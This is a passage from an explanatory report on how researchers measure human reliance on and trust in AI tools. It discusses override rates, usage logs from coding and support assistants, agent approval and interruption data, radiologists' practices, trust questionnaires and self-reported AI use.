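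Evidence from judicial elections fits that account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the election, so a low override rate in those weeks would reflect the campaign more than what judges thought of the tool.

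Finally, workers may avoid the need for an override by changing what they enter into the tool. Van der Sijs describes this in hospitals, where a doctor can type a drug's name as free text instead of choosing it from the list. The software can't check free text, so it shows no alert and records no override. With a scoring tool, a worker could change the inputs to get the recommendation she wants. Suppose the claims assessor wants to pay 15 claims that the tool would send for investigation. On ten of them, she changes "cause of damage unclear" to "hailstorm" and reruns the tool, which then recommends payment. She overrides the tool on the other five, so her recorded override rate is 5 in 100, although she rejected its original answer 15 times.

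Some such changes are honest corrections. In Allegheny County, if a worker had been able to replace the false zeros with the family's real history, the score would have been more accurate. An employer therefore needs the earlier versions of each form and a way to check the changes against the original documents.

Each of these explanations calls for different extra data:

| Possible explanation | Data that would help to test it |
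|---|---|
| The person agreed with the tool anyway | First answers on a random sample of cases, before the recommendation appears |
| The person knew something the tool didn't | A note of the fact made at the time, checked by a reviewer who doesn't know what the tool recommended |
| Alert fatigue | Time spent on each alert, and the number of alerts already seen that day |
| Defaults | A trial that randomly varies which option the software selects in advance |
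| Fear of blame | A comparison of periods or groups in which managers do and don't see who overrode the tool |
| Altered inputs | Every version of the inputs and every score, with times and the names of those who made changes |
| Trust in the tool's silence | Human review of a random sample of cases without an alert |

Employers often settle for a box in which the person gives a reason for the override. Van der Sijs favours this because it can make doctors think again and can show pharmacists the reason for the decision. The recorded reasons are rather weak evidence. A doctor in a hurry may choose whatever is at the top of the list, and filling in the box makes overriding more work, so it can lower the rate it was meant to explain. The box also leaves acceptances unexplained, since hardly any system collects reasons for agreeing.

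## Usage logs: how often and how a tool is used

Researchers can calculate an override rate only when a tool makes recommendations that someone can accept or reject, and many AI tools never make any. If the claims assessor asks a chatbot to explain a policy clause and puts half a sentence of its answer into a letter, she hasn't accepted or overridden anything that can be counted. The usage log still records that she opened the chatbot, when she opened it, and what she typed.

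### From accounts opened to whole tasks

Logs range from a bare list of account holders to a record of every keystroke. Each count can be high for reasons that have little to do with reliance:

| What the log counts | What a high number could mean besides reliance |
|---|---|
| Accounts opened | The employer created an account for everyone |
| Days active | Staff have to open the tool before they can do something else |
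| Queries sent | The answers are poor, so people keep rewording the question |
| Time on screen | People are struggling, checking carefully, or at lunch with the window open |
| Suggestions accepted | The suggestions are short and obvious, or people accept them in order to rewrite them |
| Accepted text that survives editing | The person would have written the same thing anyway, or abandoned the document |
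| Tasks handed over whole | The tasks are trivial, or the person checks every result afterwards |

A count of queries can even rank two people's reliance in the wrong order. Suppose one assessor asks about a clause, gets a usable answer and applies it. Her colleague asks the same question in four different ways, gives up and calls the legal department. The log records one query for the assessor, who relied on the tool, and four for the colleague, who used none of its answers.

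Burton-Jones and Straub would call the counts at the top of the table lean measures. A lean measure reduces the whole activity to a single figure, such as whether someone used a system or for how long. A rich measure also captures how they used it, such as which features they chose, how absorbed they were or which parts of the task they did with it.

To see whether the difference matters, they studied 229 accounting students during an exam. The students had 90 minutes to build an Excel spreadsheet and work out the best way to finance a purchase. Afterwards, 171 of them gave usable answers to a questionnaire about how they had used Excel, and independent markers scored their work.

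| Measure of use | Type | Variation in marks explained | Students with higher values got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | Lean | 9% | Lower marks |
| How absorbed the student felt | Rich | 18% | Higher marks |
| Use of features suited to the analysis | Rich | 22% | Higher marks |
| Absorption and features together | Very rich | 26% | Higher marks |

Burton-Jones and Straub don't read much into the negative relationship between minutes of Excel use and exam performance. The students did the whole exam on the computer, so minutes of use also measured how long they took, and weaker students may have needed longer. A researcher who had only measured minutes of use might have concluded that Excel made students worse at finance.

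The rich measures came from the students' own reports, not from a log. As a check, the researchers had coders rate screen recordings of 46 students and reached the same conclusion. They suggest that objective records may be better for measuring features and tasks, and questionnaires for measuring what goes on in the user's mind. Lean measures are still enough for a system administrator who only needs to know the load on a server.

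### Accepted code suggestions

Early logs from GitHub Copilot show how much usage figures can differ within a single product. Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer could accept or ignore each suggestion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched four weeks of logs to survey answers from 2,047 users. They worked at GitHub and could track each suggestion after the programmer accepted it.

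| Stage | Average per user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Points at which Copilot might have made a suggestion | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 |

"Mostly unchanged" means that the programmer had edited less than about a third of the text. Three figures could describe how much these programmers relied on Copilot: 27%, the share of the suggestions shown that they accepted; 13%, the share still intact after ten minutes; and 4%, acceptances divided by all the points at which Copilot might have made a suggestion.

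When Ziegler and colleagues compared Copilot's logs with how productive users felt, the acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of zero. They had expected surviving text to be the better measure, which seems natural because a programmer who accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later hasn't gained much. Their explanation for the result is that a rough template can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line. A programmer who accepts twenty lines and rewrites half of them may have taken the whole structure from Copilot, so heavy editing is poor evidence that she didn't rely on it.

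The number of hours people had Copilot running, the simplest measure in the comparison, had a correlation of −0.05 with perceived productivity. Even acceptance, with a correlation of 0.24, leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained, and feeling productive is different from relying on a tool. Ziegler and colleagues note that a programmer whose faulty tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be more productive.

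The acceptance rate also depends on how the software divides up its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool's developer could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the parts one after the other. Suppose a programmer accepts 27 of 100 suggestions. After the change, she rejects the same 73 at the first half and accepts both halves of the other 27. Her acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43% (54 of 127), although she has accepted the same code.

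Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between groups. Among users in the United States, acceptance was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends, but the time itself mattered very little. People accepted more at the times when they usually coded, and those who usually coded at weekends or in the evening accepted more in general, possibly because personal projects are easier to write suggestions for. A difference between two teams' acceptance rates could likewise come from their projects rather than from how carefully they check suggestions.

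### Adherence to suggested replies

Customer support logs provide a firmer basis for comparison because they record both the suggested reply and the reply sent. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average.

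Access is a very lean measure, since it records only whether a worker could use the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also report adherence:

adherence = suggestions the worker followed ÷ suggestions the assistant made

The AI firm counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. The adherence rate excludes messages for which the assistant offered no suggestion. If a worker sends 100 messages, gets suggestions for 60 and follows 23, her adherence is 38%, although the assistant shaped at most 23% of her messages. Average adherence in the study was also 38%, and the middle half of the monthly figures lay between 23% and 50%.

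Counting typed text that resembles a suggestion makes sense, because a worker may read the suggestion and retype it in her own way. But it also counts coincidental matches. The AI firm trained the assistant on the company's own chats and gave extra weight to those of the best performers, so a top performer who types her usual greeting may match a suggestion she never looked at. Similarly, the two assessors, Ana and Ben, often agreed with their tool before seeing its advice. Adherence can also miss a suggestion's influence. If a suggestion prompts a worker to ask about the customer's bank, and she words the question quite differently, the log records the suggestion as ignored.

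Adherence rose over time. Workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, less than 20%, had increased that rate by more than half by the fifth. Some rise would be expected in any group picked for an unusually low first month. But the same effect should have lowered the rate of the most adherent group, which stayed just above 50%, so the overall increase was probably real. Workers with more than a year in the job started at 30%, compared with 37% for newcomers, and caught up within five months.

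Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of workers who followed the AI's suggestions least in the first month, and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed them most. This is consistent with following the suggestions having helped, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the workers who followed them most may have had the most to gain.

The same rise in adherence seems to have had different results for different workers. The most skilled workers increased their adherence as fast as everyone else, but they gained little speed, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that some of them accepted adequate suggestions instead of making the effort to write better replies. At the same adherence of 45%, a novice could be sending better answers than before and an expert worse ones. The log can't distinguish these cases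 because it doesn't show whether each suggestion was better than what the worker would have written.

Newer studies are designed to separate access to a tool from use of it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba with an assistant that proposes a diagnosis of the customer's problem and then a solution. Only the support worker sees the proposals, and the paper notes that this design lets researchers distinguish having the assistant from using its suggestions.

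### Agents, permission and interruption

Programmers now give whole jobs to AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. A log of an agent's work shows what the user let it do without asking and when the user stopped it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines such logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

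People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

On a scale from low to high reliance, the increase in automatic approval looks like more reliance and the increase in interruptions looks like less, so an index that combined them might show no change. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work without approving each step and interrupts when something goes wrong.

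Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent in some form. That is plausible, but the two averages don't prove that the same people both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent. If every session had the same number of turns, all the interruptions could come from the 60% of sessions without full automatic approval, at a rate of 15% of turns. To rule this out, an analyst would need the interruption rate within sessions that had full automatic approval.

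An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error, because people also stop agents when they are tired of waiting. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

These trends could have other causes. The software starts with manual approval, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

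Usage figures can also change because the agent changes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they had stopped paying attention or because there was less to correct, and the rise in success makes the second explanation more likely. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way when a tool is accurate.

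Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. If an agent asks at the right moment, the user doesn't have to interrupt it, so a low interruption rate may partly reflect the agent's behaviour. Developers also don't always mean the same thing by an interruption. The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, report interruptions in about 7% of chats in one mode, but they count the times the software stops to ask the user.

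Independent evidence is more limited. Anthropic cites a study by Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, but it doesn't show how closely those developers watched the agent work.

For oversight, the timing of checks can matter more than their number. A user who interrupts an agent a minute after it edits a file badly can still restore the file, but interrupting it after it has emailed the wrong customer is too late. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A log that marked irreversible actions and showed whether a person had approved each one in advance would help a supervisor more than the overall approval rate.

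### What happens after the click

Even a detailed log usually records only what happens on screen. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) examined what happens off screen as well. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, where doctors used AI tools to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. Over ten months, the researchers spent more than 500 hours observing and took notes on over 1,000 cases.

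The radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion and then clicked to display the AI's result. A log of those clicks would show equal use across the departments. But only the lung specialists regularly worked the results into their diagnoses. In the other two departments, the radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. The tools were alike in many ways. All three had good published accuracy, and none gave reasons for its results.

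When the lung tool marked a spot that a radiologist hadn't, the radiologist would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring images, adjust the contrast and look at older scans. One doctor examined three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another examined two, recognised both as normal bone and rejected them. The second doctor's override rate would be 100%, the same as that of a colleague who dismissed every mark without examining it. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists who overruled the AI after investigating this way were more confident in their final report, so the tool had affected their work without changing the diagnosis.

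An analyst might be able to tell these doctors apart with a more detailed log. If the viewing software stored every zoom and change of contrast, the analyst could count how often these actions came after an AI mark. Comparing departments would still be unfair, because a lung scan consists of hundreds of images that a doctor can scroll through, whereas a bone-age X-ray offers much less to explore. A low count for the X-ray might therefore be due to the type of image rather than the doctor.

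The study covers a single hospital, and doctors may behave differently with a researcher in the room. Many of the doctors observed were also teaching trainees and explaining their reasoning aloud, which made their thinking unusually easy to observe. Still, an observer can see a doctor hesitate over a result, which a click count doesn't record.

Observation can also reveal resistance that looks like use. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) compares newsrooms and criminal courts, and describes staff in both who worked around the official tools by dragging their feet, gaming the systems or criticising them openly. If court staff filled in a risk score for every defendant but then ignored it, the usage log would still show the tool being used in every case.

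### Hidden and compulsory use

The employer's log misses some AI use. Suppose the insurance company blocks its official chatbot from discussing injuries. An assessor with a difficult injury claim copies the details into a chatbot on her own phone and types its answer into the file. The company's log records no AI use that day. If she does this often, she could be the heaviest user in the office but appear from the log to prefer working without AI.

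The use that official logs miss is unlikely to be random. People have most reason to turn to a personal account when the official tool is weak, when a rule forbids what they want to do, or when they would rather their manager didn't know. The official log could then show the least use on the kinds of work where staff depend on AI the most. An employer could ask staff about this use, but self-reports can differ from the logs, and few people will volunteer that they have broken a rule.

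Compulsory use creates the opposite error. Burton-Jones and Straub collected measures from earlier research, and they list whether use is voluntary or mandatory separately from how often people use a system. The distinction is easy to miss on a dashboard, where the claims assessor's compulsory log-ins look the same as voluntary ones.

An employer can still learn something from use beyond what the rule requires. If assessors must open the tool once per claim, the employer can count how often they go back to it, ask a further question or open it on claims that the rule exempts. The employer can learn more when the rule changes. If assessors open the tool on 100% of claims while it is compulsory and on 35% once it becomes optional, the 35% is a much better guide to how useful they find it, though habit may keep it high for a while.

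### Whether frequent use means reliance

Frequency would measure reliance if every use of a tool affected decisions about equally. For a tool that people consult case by case, the number of decisions it changes directly is:

decisions changed = cases × share in which the person opens the tool × share of those in which its output changes the decision

A usage log supplies the number of cases and how often the person opened the tool. It says nothing about how often the output made a difference, and that share can vary enormously, as with these three hypothetical assessors:

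| Assessor | Reason for opening the tool | Claims on which they open it, out of 100 | Share of those in which it changes the decision | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | To check the tool for mistakes | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Elif | To settle claims she can't decide alone | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Farid | Because the company requires it | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Elif opens the tool a tenth as often as Dana, but it changes four times as many of her decisions. If Elif's ten claims are also the largest, the difference in money is even greater. Dana and Farid have identical logs. Dana's constant use is a form of supervision, but an employer might mistake it for dependence and send her to training on trusting AI too much.

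As with overrides, an employer can estimate the missing share from first answers, from cases that people handle without the tool, or from accidental outages. When the support assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study went down, the workers who had followed it most closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, but they suggest that a person can use a tool heavily and still manage without it for a time.

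Frequency of use limits how many decisions a tool can directly change. If someone opens it on 10 claims, it can directly change at most 10 decisions, so a nearly empty log is fairly good evidence of low reliance on that tool, provided that nobody else passes on its answers. A full log is much weaker evidence of high reliance, because the tool may have changed all, some or none of the decisions.

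## Stated trust and self-reported use

Dana and Farid have identical usage logs, but a manager who asked why they open the tool would learn that Dana is checking it and Farid is following a rule. Asking people can reveal things that logs don't record, but the answers are easy to misread because surveys ask about several different things.

### Four kinds of question

| What the survey asks about | Example | What the answer describes |
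|---|---|---|
| Trust in a given system | "I am confident in the system" | An attitude to one tool |
| General readiness to trust machines | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | A lasting disposition, whatever the tool |
| Intention | "I would follow the system's recommendation" | A forecast of the person's own behaviour |
| Remembered use | "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" | The person's recollection of what they do |

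The examples of trust, readiness and intention come from questionnaires that McGrath and colleagues gave participants in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). The question about use comes from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as quoted in Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

One person can answer the four questions quite differently. The claims assessor may be wary of her pricing tool, fairly trusting of machines in general, willing to follow the tool on small claims, and unsure how often she opened it last month.

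People still often treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* bases "rely" on the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to. *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* (1996) notes that researchers often take the hours people report using a system as a sign that they accept it. Some trust scales also include a good deal about people's intentions. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to follow the AI's advice, and one of the scale's statements is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice."

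### How researchers build a trust scale

People usually rate each statement in a trust scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers average the ratings of several statements because each rating depends partly on how a person reads the wording, and these differences tend to cancel out.

Kopka and colleagues documented unusually well how they developed their scale. They first defined trust and distrust, then had a language model write 60 candidate statements. Software removed those that were too similar or didn't fit clearly with the others, which left 28. Ten experts judged the relevance of each statement, and the researchers kept the ten highest-rated statements. Thirty members of the public checked that the wording was clear. Finally, 385 people in the UK completed the scale after receiving health advice from an AI, so that the researchers could compare their ratings with their answers to other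 questionnaires and with what the participants did.

The most widely used trust scale is much less well documented. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) identified groups of words that people associate with trust in machines, and produced 12 statements from them. Five express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable". The work passed 6 of 13 checks (46%) in an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of scales. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of whether the scale was reliable or valid. They also couldn't tell how the words became statements, or whether anyone had tested the statements before publication.

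One of the 12 statements is "I am familiar with the system", which seems out of place, since people can be very familiar with a machine they don't trust. Later data support this doubt. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) estimated how closely each of the seven favourable statements followed the trust they are all supposed to measure. The familiarity statement scored 0.49, and the other six scored between 0.75 and 0.96.

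### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale because people's ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95. On this view, a researcher can reverse the ratings for the five statements that express distrust, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average the ratings for all 12 statements into one trust score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this view with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. People rated the working systems much higher on the trust scale, with averages of 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, and 4.1 and 2.1 for the cars.

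The researchers then used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate things a scale measures by finding which answers rise and fall together. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one factor. The researchers wanted a score below 0.06 on a common index of misfit, but the single-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. The two-factor model passed two other tests of fit.

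The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, much weaker than −0.95. This probably overstates how closely the two are linked, because it combines responses to good and bad videos, and a bad video both lowers trust and raises distrust. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests a correlation closer to −0.5 among people who saw the same kind of video.

The two factors could also result from how the statements are worded. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and some people answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports separating trust from distrust. They also found that positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were true opposites, the two correlations should be similar in size.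 A more direct test would add negatively worded statements about trust, such as "The system is unreliable", and see which factor they fell under.

Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide important differences between people. Suppose a new assessor has never used the pricing tool and rates both trust and distrust at 2. An experienced colleague knows that the tool prices bodywork well and engines badly, and rates trust at 5 and distrust at 6.2. If a researcher reverses the distrust ratings and averages all 12 statements, both people score 3.7, even though the newcomer needs some experience with the tool and her colleague may already know exactly when to check it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust.

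McGrath and colleagues viewed the single score more favourably. In four studies with about 900 people in the United States, they described AI systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. In each study, trust on the 12-statement scale was higher for the better systems. They also found two factors, but concluded that the full scale was fit for use, partly because people's answers to its statements were so consistent with one another.

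This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which in its simplest form is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha rises with the number of statements, even if they measure two different things. Suppose the five distrust statements (after reversal) correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do the seven trust statements, and statements from different groups correlate at 0.5. The average correlation is then 0.59, and alpha is 0.95. McGrath and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.94 in their first two studies, which fits a scale that measures two things just as well as a scale that measures one.

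Twelve statements also take too long to ask repeatedly when a researcher wants to track trust during a task. McGrath and colleagues therefore made a three-statement version about whether people feel confident in the AI, find it reliable and think they can trust it. It distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale. However, all three statements come from the favourable half, so the short version doesn't measure distrust separately. It would give the new assessor a 2 and her colleague a 5, and miss the colleague's doubts about engines.

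Researchers still don't agree on what a trust scale should contain. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in China and the United States and identified four parts of trust: emotional trust, trust in competence, belief in the system's good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk.

### Why predicting an intention is the easier test

McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendation. In the first two studies, a statistical model that combined trust with the system's quality and facts about the person explained more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. Trust was the strongest predictor.

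This result shows that people who say they trust a system also say they would follow it. The participants read a short story about an AI, then answered both sets of questions about it in one sitting, on similar seven-point scales. A tendency to choose high numbers, or a wish to appear consistent, would strengthen the correlation between their answers. The short scale was also more likely to correlate with intention because McGrath and colleagues chose its statements partly for how well they did so in the first two studies.

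Following a recommendation in a story also has no real consequences. At work, circumstances can keep people from doing what they planned, as when the assessor had no time to check engine claims after the hailstorm. McGrath and colleagues point out that people don't always do what they intend, and call for studies of actual behaviour.

Kopka and colleagues ran such a test. Each of their 385 participants read one description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days, and looking after the problem at home. They then saw an AI's advice, chose again, and filled in the questionnaires.

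The researchers excluded the 239 people whose first choice already matched the advice. Among the other 146, anyone whose second choice matched the advice counted as relying on it. This is the switch rate, measured with one decision per person. It doesn't count partial movement toward the advice, so someone who first chose emergency care, saw advice to stay at home and settled on a doctor's appointment would count as not relying on the AI.

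| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Distrust of this piece of advice | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| The 12-statement scale of Jian and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General readiness to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

(The 2025 preprint gave 0.37 for trust, and some readers may know that figure.)

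A correlation of 0.35 is useful but modest. Trust accounts for about 12% of the variation in who switched. If half of the 146 people had switched, roughly 65% of the more trusting half would have done so, compared with 35% of the less trusting half. A manager who used the scale to predict who follows the AI's advice would be wrong about roughly one in three of the people it picked out.

General readiness to trust technology predicted switching much less well than trust in the advice did, and its correlation with switching could easily be zero. The two questionnaires are therefore not interchangeable, even though their scores had a correlation of 0.53.

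Kopka and colleagues conclude that their scale is more closely related to reliance than the older one. This is likely, since the statements in their scale refer to the advice that people had just read. But a standard test of the difference between 0.35 and 0.24 gives a p-value of about 0.09, if the two scales are as closely related among these 146 people as in the whole sample. Scharowski and colleagues had left open whether high distrust would predict behaviour better than low trust. In this study, distrust predicted behaviour less well than trust did.

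The true correlation between trust and switching could be stronger or weaker than 0.35. A single yes-or-no decision is a very rough measure of how readily a person follows advice, which lowers the correlation. But people rated their trust after making their final choice. Someone who has just changed their mind because of an AI has a reason to report trusting it, which would raise the correlation. To forecast behaviour, a study would have to measure trust first and then observe many decisions.

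### What people remember about their use

People are not very good at reporting how much they use a tool, even though use is a matter of fact and so seems simpler to ask about than trust. Straub and colleagues compared workers' reports of their computer use with the computers' records. They expected a close relationship but found a weak one, and concluded that researchers should treat reported and recorded use as separate constructs. A later replication with a web-based system found a stronger relationship but still treated the two as separate.

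Part of the disagreement comes from what the log counts. *Biases in Retrospective Self-Reports of Time Use* compares the reports of 401 managers and professionals with their computer records. On average, they reported 3.9 hours a day, while the computers recorded 2.7 hours of active use, so people seemed to exaggerate by more than 40%. But the computers were connected for 4.0 hours a day, and by that standard the average report was nearly right. People may have counted the time they spent reading or thinking with the system open.

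People who over-report their use can offset those who under-report it, so a group's average can be accurate even when individual reports are not. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 106 results on digital media and found that self-reports were rarely accurate and correlated only moderately with logged use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use matched the logs even less closely, so a person who feels dependent on a device isn't necessarily a heavy user of it.

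Early research on AI similarly suggests that people misjudge what they use it for as well as how much. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants described their use of chatbots and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They tended to underestimate how often they asked subjective, personal questions. These uses were frequent in the histories but missing or low in people's own accounts in 49% of cases, compared with 19% for other uses. The paper suggests that people may not realise how often they ask such questions. They may also have been reluctant to mention them, although all of them had agreed to share their chats.

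In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to logs from the ChatGPT accounts the researchers provided, and raised use of any generative AI by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports. The 5-point difference may reflect under-reporting, but it could also arise if every student reported truthfully. Each figure compares students with and without permission, so the self-reported effect would be smaller if a few students without permission used AI outside the provided accounts and said so.

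The students' reports of using AI to explain concepts roughly matched the logs, but they reported using it for drafting and editing less often than the logs suggested. They may have underreported these uses because they expected teachers to disapprove. Forgetting could also explain part of the gap, as could errors by the language model that sorted the chats into categories.

### Reluctance to admit AI use

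People have reasons to hide their use of AI. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students, who overwhelmingly described concealing it from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools", and others would tell colleagues but not clients. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025) describes students who fear accusations of cheating and employees who fear seeming lazy or incompetent.

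The interviews suggest that people's answers about their AI use depend on who is asking. The interviewees did tell researchers about their use, so the interviews don't show that they would lie in an anonymous survey. But a named questionnaire from an employer is likely to miss more AI use than an anonymous one from a university. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) measures how far students intend to hide their use, which, like an intention to follow advice, is not a record of behaviour.

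People can also feel pressure to appear favorable to AI. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would not tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI". In a company that rewards staff for using AI, people may report more use than the logs record.

Embarrassment can distort usage logs too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which workers on an online labour marketplace competed for longer contracts. They relied less on AI when a human-resources evaluator could see whether they had used it, because they feared that using it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. People who know their use is logged can therefore change the record by using AI less or moving to a private account. Even when survey answers and logs agree, both may be biased in the same way.

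### When use rises and trust falls

Large surveys can show use and trust moving in opposite directions. The best-known example is the Stack Overflow survey, with figures here from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and The Decoder:

| Share of developers who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | not given | 43% | 33% |
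| View AI tools positively | over 70% | over 70% | 60% |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by 10. The two can move in opposite directions because they are different things. A programmer can use a tool more because it saves time and still trust it less because she has now seen its mistakes.

The size of the rise in use is less certain than it appears in the table. Our World in Data notes that in 2025 Stack Overflow replaced its yes-or-no question with one about how often people used AI. A developer who tries an AI tool once a month might have answered "no" in 2024 and "monthly" in 2025. Respondents also choose to take part, and Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, points out that most heard about the survey through Stack Overflow's own channels. Developers who now take all their questions to an AI have less reason to visit the site, so the survey may miss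 some of the heaviest users.

The 2026 results show how much the wording of a trust question matters. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". (The Decoder gives 33% for that year.) But the 2025 figure concerned trust in accuracy, and the 2026 question offered a different set of answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
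|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily check the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer except the fourth and the last. More than half of these respondents said they trust AI when they can easily check its work, and many of them might have chosen "distrust" on an ordinary scale. Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, and counting only those who would trust it with important decisions gives 7%. Trust may well have risen in 2026, since the share with a favourable view of AI rose to 62%, but the jump from 31% to 87% is mostly due to the change in the question.

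Group trends also don't show how individuals changed. In a group of 100 developers matching the 2024 and 2025 figures, 17 might have started using AI because their employers insisted, while their opinion of it stayed low. Another ten, who had used it all along, might have lost trust after some bad experiences but kept using it. Use would then rise from 62 to 79 and trust would fall from 43 to 33, although nobody both started using AI and lost trust in it. The totals would be the same if the ten who lost trust were among the 17 who started using AI.

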